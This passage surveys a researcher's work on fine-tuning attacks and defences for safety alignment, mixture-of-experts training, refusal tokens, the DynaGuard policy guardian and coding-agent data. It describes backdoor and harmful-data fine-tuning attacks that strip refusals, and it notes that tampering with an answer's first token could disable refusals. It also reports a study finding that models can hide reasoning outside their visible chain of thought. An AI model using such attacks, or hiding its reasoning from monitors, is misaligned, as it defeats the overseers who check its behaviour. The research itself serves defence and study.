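They also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, because the restraint has no effect at the very start. The next table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers after fine-tuning with and without each measure. The first three datasets are attacks and the last three are harmless.

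| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary + warm-up | Restrained | Restrained + warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with its trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

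The paper mainly compares the first and last columns, so some of the improvement it attributes to the new objective comes from the warm-up. On harmless data, the warm-up alone produces nearly all of the improvement. The objective matters far more against the attacks, although defending against the obedience examples requires both. On Gemma, the two together cut the success rates of the three attacks from 81.6–83.6% to 1.9–9.1%.

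Restraining every token equally worked less well. A strong uniform restraint cut the harmful rate on the first dataset to 0.5%, but the model solved only 2.1% of maths problems after training on them. A weak uniform restraint left the harmful rate at 86.2%. These results support the claim that the first few tokens are decisive. With the restraint concentrated on those tokens, Llama solved 37.4% of the maths problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its scores on the other two harmless tasks fell by at most 1.6 points, and Gemma's scores hardly changed.

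The remedy suits companies that let customers fine-tune models on the company's servers. It cannot protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can fine-tune it with the ordinary objective.

### The ICLR award

In April 2025 the paper won one of ICLR's three Outstanding Paper Awards. According to ICLR's (2025) announcement, the committee started with 36 papers that had exceptional review scores or a recommendation from area chairs, then ranked the finalists on criteria including theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour. The announcement contains no reasons specific to this paper.

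Panda continued this line of research at Maryland, including work on refusal tokens and DynaGuard. The *Grantmaking* page of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, lists an award to him at Maryland for "Securing Alignment" against jailbreaks, supplied openings and fine-tuning attacks. His CV lists a $150,000 FAR.AI grant but gives its subject as dataset optimisation.

### Later findings

Later researchers have mostly accepted that alignment is shallow and tried to explain why. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal, partly because they influence every later prediction. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that people usually put a refusal at the start of a response, and that standard training penalises a model for moving far from its original predictions.

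*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. A base model tends to continue an answer the way it began. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that this tendency keeps the training signal weak at late positions, so repeated updates barely change the model's behavior there. It suggests breaking the tendency at late positions too, a similar idea to the recovery examples.

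Other methods also produce deeper effects. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with DPO, a standard method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total and made the models more resistant to supplied openings. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 with DPO and 9.0 with staged training. DPO therefore had some effect deep in the answer, which suggests that shallowness is a matter of degree. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) presents a method that aligns a model while it is answering. In a test on 50 harmful requests, the method made words such as "cannot" and "illegal" more likely at every position.

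*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies the claim that safety alignment is shallow. It examined models' internal activity after inserting, partway through their answers, the markers that normally introduce a model's turn in a conversation. The activity at these markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the answers got longer. Models' outputs may therefore be shallowly aligned even though a strong signal of harm persists inside the models.

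*Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* argues that shallow alignment is a special case of a broader weakness, in which inserting a short piece of text at any point in an answer can change how safe the rest is. The recovery examples address only part of this problem because their harmful text always comes at the beginning of the answer.

The evidence on newer models is incomplete. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as a known property of current models, but cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for this. Its training method shifts the main effect to a later stage, when the model assesses the request before deciding how to reply. Shallowness is therefore not inevitable. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the token-by-token comparison on the leading commercial models, because it requires detailed predictions from both the finished model and its unaligned base.

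### Lottery Ticket Adaptation

Fine-tuning can erase a model's existing skills as well as its refusals. *Lottery Ticket Adaptation* (2024) presents a method, LoTA, that aims to prevent this by changing only a small part of the model. Panda was first author, Berivan Isik of Stanford second, Qi third and Mittal last. LoTA first fine-tunes the whole model and finds the weights that changed most, usually the top 10%. It then resets the model and retrains only those weights. Like SparseFed, it relies on the largest changes to account for most of what matters. A companion method, LoTTO, trains the next skill on weights that the first skill did not use.

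The main tests used Mistral-7B, an open model, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to GPT-4's own. LoTA matched ordinary fine-tuning at 19.0%, while LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights, reached 15.3%. The researchers then trained the models on maths, reasoning and database queries. The score fell to 0.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 15.9% with LoTA and LoTTO. The average on the new tasks was slightly lower with LoTA and LoTTO, at 73.8% instead of 75.0%.

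The new methods also preserved more of the model's refusals. A model that had refused 93.1% of harmful requests refused 19.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and 63.4% when the new methods were used. Panda and colleagues do not present this as a defence against deliberate attacks, since anyone with the weights and enough data can still remove the refusals.

LoTA needs an extra round of training to choose the weights, which makes it slower than LoRA. Choosing them at random avoids the extra round, but it lowered performance on instruction following by 20%. *Exploring the Dual Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Finetuning Through Specialised Sparsification* has since investigated whether randomly chosen weights can be made to work just as well.

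On his website, Panda lists a Best Paper prize for LoTA from WANT, a 2024 ICML workshop on efficient training. ICML's listing confirms that Panda and colleagues had a contributed talk there, but the source for the prize is his own website.

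## Maryland and Together AI, 2024 to 2026

After Princeton, Panda turned mainly to methods for building language models. His latest CV, from May 2026, lists three posts since then: AI research at the bank Capital One in 2024, the fellowship with Tom Goldstein at Maryland from 2024 to 2026, and, from 2025, a job as staff research scientist at Together AI, a cloud company for training and running AI models. A footnote in one of his papers describes the Capital One post as an internship.

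His last two posts overlap, and his website seems to contradict the CV. In February 2026 he was still listed on the site as a postdoc on the job market, but its newest item was from November 2025, and Together AI named him that February as one of the creators of a dataset. He therefore probably joined the company around the end of 2025, before his fellowship ended. The latest dated evidence of his current role is from July 2026, when Together AI listed him as a researcher on its ICML conference page.

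At Maryland his interests were mixtures of experts, scaling laws and decentralised training, according to TRAILS. His CV lists 21 students he advised in Goldstein's group. Several of them led the papers below, on which Panda usually appears late in the author list. Capital One stayed involved, and its staff co-wrote the papers on dense backpropagation, refusal tokens and DynaGuard.

### Training a mixture of experts

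Panda's main paper from this period is *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025). He and Vatsal Baherwani contributed equally. The last two of the seven authors are Goldstein and Supriyo Chakraborty, a co-author of SparseFed. The group presented an early version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and the final version at the main conference in 2025.

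In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture of experts splits part of a layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more weights without much more computation per token.

The router gives each of the N experts a score and converts the scores into positive weights π that add up to 1:

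π = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, and W is the part of the router that training adjusts. The layer runs only the K experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ πᵢ · Eᵢ(x), over the K chosen experts

The update to W depends on how the output y would change if πᵢ were slightly larger, which is given by Eᵢ(x), the output of expert i. If expert i did not run, this output is unknown and ordinary training treats it as zero, so the router cannot learn that an expert it did not choose would have done better. Running every expert would solve this problem, but the reason for using a mixture of experts is to avoid that computation.

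Panda and colleagues fill the gap with an average. Their method, Default MoE, keeps a running average Êᵢ of each expert's outputs and updates it at every training step:

new Êᵢ = β · old Êᵢ + (1 − β) · (average output of expert i in this step)

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. The layer uses the real output of each chosen expert and the running average for every other expert. FetchSGD addressed a similar problem by also keeping a low-overhead record of what a top-k selection left out.

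For example, suppose there are three experts, K is 1, each output is a single number, and a larger total would reduce the model's error. Training then changes the score of expert i in proportion to πᵢ(vᵢ − v̄), where vᵢ is the output that training assumes for expert i and v̄ is the π-weighted average of these outputs.

| | Expert 1 (chosen) | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router's weight π | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
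| True output | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Running average | not needed | 4 | 2 |
| Score change, ordinary training | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Score change, Default MoE | −0.30 | +0.42 | −0.12 |
| Score change, all experts run | −0.35 | +0.69 | −0.34 |

Expert 2 would have been the best choice, but ordinary training makes the router less likely to pick it next time. Default MoE moves all three scores in the right direction.

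The paper argues that the errors from using averages cancel out over many tokens. Strictly, this requires the tokens an expert receives to resemble those it does not, and a good router makes them differ, so the researchers' direct measurement is more convincing. They ran all eight experts in a trained model to find the true gradient for the router, then compared it with the gradients from the two methods that need less computation. Default MoE came closer, most clearly in the first few layers, where the router is least certain and the ignored experts matter most.

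### How much it helped

The main tests used models with 1.96 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens of educational web text. Default MoE needed 9% fewer tokens than ordinary routing to reach the same quality of prediction. The benefit on 13 standard benchmarks was smaller:

| Model | Ordinary routing | Default MoE | Benchmarks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 experts, 1 active | 46.9 | 47.9 | 11 of 13 |
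| 32 experts, 4 active | 49.4 | 49.5 | 7 of 13 |

Each average has an uncertainty of about 0.4 points. The paper reports that Default MoE outperforms ordinary routing on both models, but the difference on the second could easily be due to chance.

In shorter runs of 10 billion tokens, Default MoE predicted text better than ordinary routing in all five combinations of total and active experts that the researchers tried, and at every size from 557 million to 7.33 billion weights. It also tolerated a higher learning rate that caused sudden jumps in error in ordinary training. With 32 experts and one active, however, it overtook ordinary routing only after about 10 billion tokens.

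In Panda and colleagues' speed tests, the method slowed training by 1.85% on the 1.96-billion-weight model and by 0.18% on the largest one, which is within normal variation. The averages add about 0.03% to the memory used by the experts' weights.

Comparisons with rival methods are less conclusive. Default MoE did better than SparseMixer, which estimates the router's gradient differently, but SparseMixer's developers had already found that it trails ordinary routing for the first 500 billion tokens, and these tests were far shorter than that. The researchers spent more than 1,000 GPU hours on another rival, ReMoE, but couldn't get it to train properly, so they have no result for it. They suggest that earlier methods looked better than they were because they were compared with baselines that balanced the load between experts poorly. All the models in this study used an improved form of balancing,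 which makes ordinary routing harder to beat.

The tests also covered only models in which experts accept every token sent to them. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that this design may not suit industry, and did not train the models enough to test them on programming, harder mathematics or reasoning. Companies were still interested in the method, and Panda gave a talk on it at xAI in September 2025.

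### Gemstones

Another Maryland project was about how far developers can trust scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller training runs to predict how well a larger model will perform. Developers use them to decide how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. Most of these formulas come from models with similar shapes and training settings.

The Gemstones project varied these choices. Its team released more than 4,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with up to 2 billion weights that differed in width, depth and learning rate. They found that a scaling law's recommendations can change greatly with the design of the experiment and even with the checkpoints used to fit it. A developer who relies on a single published formula may therefore build a model of the wrong size or shape. Sean McLeish led the paper, which appeared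 at NeurIPS in 2025, and Panda was seventh of eight authors.

### Letting users decide what a model refuses

On his website, Panda says his goal is to build useful systems. He considers a system useful if it does what its users want, adapts to them personally and is one they can develop and deploy themselves. He links these qualities to safety, privacy and efficiency respectively. He defines safety as the ability to control a system's behaviour, without mentioning harm to other people. His CV links to recordings of three talks on his earlier work on poisoning and privacy, all given at Google between 2021 and 2024.

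Two Maryland papers put this idea of safety into practice. The first, *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), presents a way to adjust how often a model refuses requests after it has been trained. Developers usually control refusals through the training data, so they have to retrain the model to change the rate. Panda was sixth of nine authors, and he and Neel Jain did most of their work on the paper during their Capital One internships.

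Jain and colleagues added one of two special tokens to the start of every example answer, one for refusals and the other for normal answers. After training, the model begins each answer by predicting one of these tokens. It refuses if the probability of the refusal token is above a threshold set by the developer, so raising the threshold produces fewer refusals.

The paper illustrates this with the question of when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which he did not write. With a low threshold, the model rejected the premise and named H. G. Wells as the author, but with a high threshold it answered that Orwell wrote the book in 1952. Refusals can prevent false answers as well as dangerous ones.

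The researchers tested a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 that it should answer. They could change the rates of correct and mistaken refusals by moving the threshold, without retraining the model. When the training data included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, the model also balanced the two rates better than one trained without the tokens. In another experiment, the researchers used five refusal tokens, each for a different reason to refuse, such as an unsafe or incomplete request, and could suppress one kind of refusal at a time.

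The method uses the weakness behind shallow alignment to let the model's operator control refusals, but anyone else who can interfere with the first token of an answer could presumably switch them off too.

### Checking a chatbot against written rules

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) puts the control in a separate guardian model, which reads a chatbot's conversations and flags unacceptable answers. Most guardian models look for fixed categories of harm, such as violence or hate speech, but a company may have other concerns. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered. DynaGuard instead uses a policy written by its user, which might forbid discounts or require the chatbot to get consent before it changes a database. It can give a quick verdict or reason first, and it can explain which rule the chatbot broke. Panda was ninth of ten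 authors, and his CV lists the paper under ICLR 2026.

To train DynaGuard, the researchers built a dataset called DynaBench, with 40,000 policies and simulated conversations that follow or break them. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined the rules into policies. GPT-4o then checked each conversation against one rule at a time, because models check single rules more reliably than the long lists DynaGuard has to apply all at once. People who reviewed 743 of the more difficult training examples agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

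The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The test policies contain no rules from the training data.

| Model | DynaBench policies | Average of six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, without reasoning | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, its starting model | 60.7 | 68.8 |
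| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

DynaGuard is much better than other guardian models on written policies. On conventional safety it is about level with the best of them, although the abstract claims that it surpasses them. The abstract also calls it competitive with frontier reasoning models, but the only commercial model in this comparison is the small GPT-4o-mini.

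Much of the improvement comes from the training data. A smaller model scored 33.3 on DynaBench after training on conventional safety examples and 75.4 after training on DynaBench examples. DynaGuard's explanations also helped another model, Ministral-8B, correct its mistakes. Its accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8% when it could try again after receiving an explanation of which instructions it had broken. None of the three rival guardian models tested improved its accuracy.

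*AdaGuard* (2026) cites DynaGuard as an earlier guardian for user-defined policies and trains its own models to identify every rule that an AI agent has broken.

### Grants and research on reasoning

Panda's website lists four grants in 2025, totalling $988,000. Three came from Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research among other causes, and one from Longview, another philanthropic organisation. His CV describes several of them differently.

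| Amount | Website | CV |
|---|---|---|
| $218,000 | Open Philanthropy, encoded reasoning | Open Philanthropy, efficient reasoning |
| $310,000 | Open Philanthropy, reasoning models | Open Philanthropy, encoded reasoning |
| $310,000 | Open Philanthropy, pretraining datasets | Open Philanthropy, dataset optimisation |
| $150,000 | Longview, pretraining datasets (2025) | FAR.AI, dataset optimisation (2024) |

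Good Ventures' record *University of Maryland — Study on Encoded Reasoning in LLMs* confirms a $218,000 grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for a one-year study led by Panda and Goldstein. So the website gives the right purpose in the first case, and the CV's own link for this grant leads to a page on encoded reasoning. Panda is the only source for the two grants of $310,000. FAR.AI did fund him, but to make alignment more secure, so the CV may have confused two separate awards. If so, Longview is the likelier source of the $150,000 for datasets.

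People can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for mistakes or bad intentions. This check fails if the model uses encoded reasoning, hiding steps in wording that looks innocent. The grant paid for a study of whether and how models do this when solving maths problems. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda report that models can do part of their reasoning without showing it in the text. Panda also co-wrote a paper for the NeurIPS 2025 workshops on models that reason more than they need to.

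### Coding agents and reinforcement learning at Together AI

Panda's earliest dated work with his present employer, Together AI, is the company's *CoderForge-Preview*, a dataset for training coding agents, released on 25 February 2026. He is seventh of 18 authors. The project's core leads were Alpay Ariyak, Zhongzhu Zhou and Qingyang Wu.

A coding agent works in steps, such as reading files, running commands, editing code and checking the result. To collect examples, the team gave a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, about 51,000 tasks from 1,655 software projects, mostly bugs to fix. The model made several attempts at each task, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The team recorded 258,134 attempts and ran each project's tests on the resulting code, which passed in 155,144 cases. Generating the data cost about $130,000.

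The team then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on only the successful attempts. It solved 59.4% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified on the first try, which Together AI described as the best result at the time for a model of up to 32 billion weights trained on open data. A version with 4 billion weights solved 43.0%. To keep test answers out of the training data, the team removed tasks that had the same problem statement as a test problem or started from the same version of the same project. This filter would still allow other tasks from those projects, so familiarity with their code may have helped the models.

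All the examples used one set of tools, and none included a user stepping in while the agent worked. Together AI warns that models trained on them may do worse with other tools, when building new features, or in conversation with a user. It planned to improve the fine-tuned model next with reinforcement learning, Panda's field at the company.

His CV names him first, ahead of the rest of the Together AI team, on XORL, a framework for training large models. Reinforcement learning with XORL is a loop, which Together AI's *Server Training for RL* sets out:

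1. One server runs the current model on a set of prompts. It returns the answers and the probability that the model gave to each token.
2. The user's own program scores the answers, for example by running code or checking a sum.
3. A second server uses the scores to update the model's weights.
4. XORL copies the new weights to the first server, and the loop starts again.

One scoring method that XORL supports is GRPO, which the DynaGuard team also used. It compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt:

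A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is an answer's score, and A sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, and two of eight attempts at a maths problem are right, A is about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training therefore encourages a right answer more strongly when the model usually fails the problem than when it usually solves it.

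The weights may have changed since the model wrote an answer. XORL can correct for this by comparing a token's recorded probability with its current one. If a token had a probability of 0.2 when the model wrote it and has one of 0.3 now, the correction multiplies the token's effect by 1.5.

The ready-made settings range from a model with 8 billion weights on four GPUs to a mixture of experts with 235 billion weights on 64 GPUs. Together AI also gives XORL special support for mixtures of experts, including a way to store and reuse the router's choices. At Maryland, Panda had studied how to train such routers.
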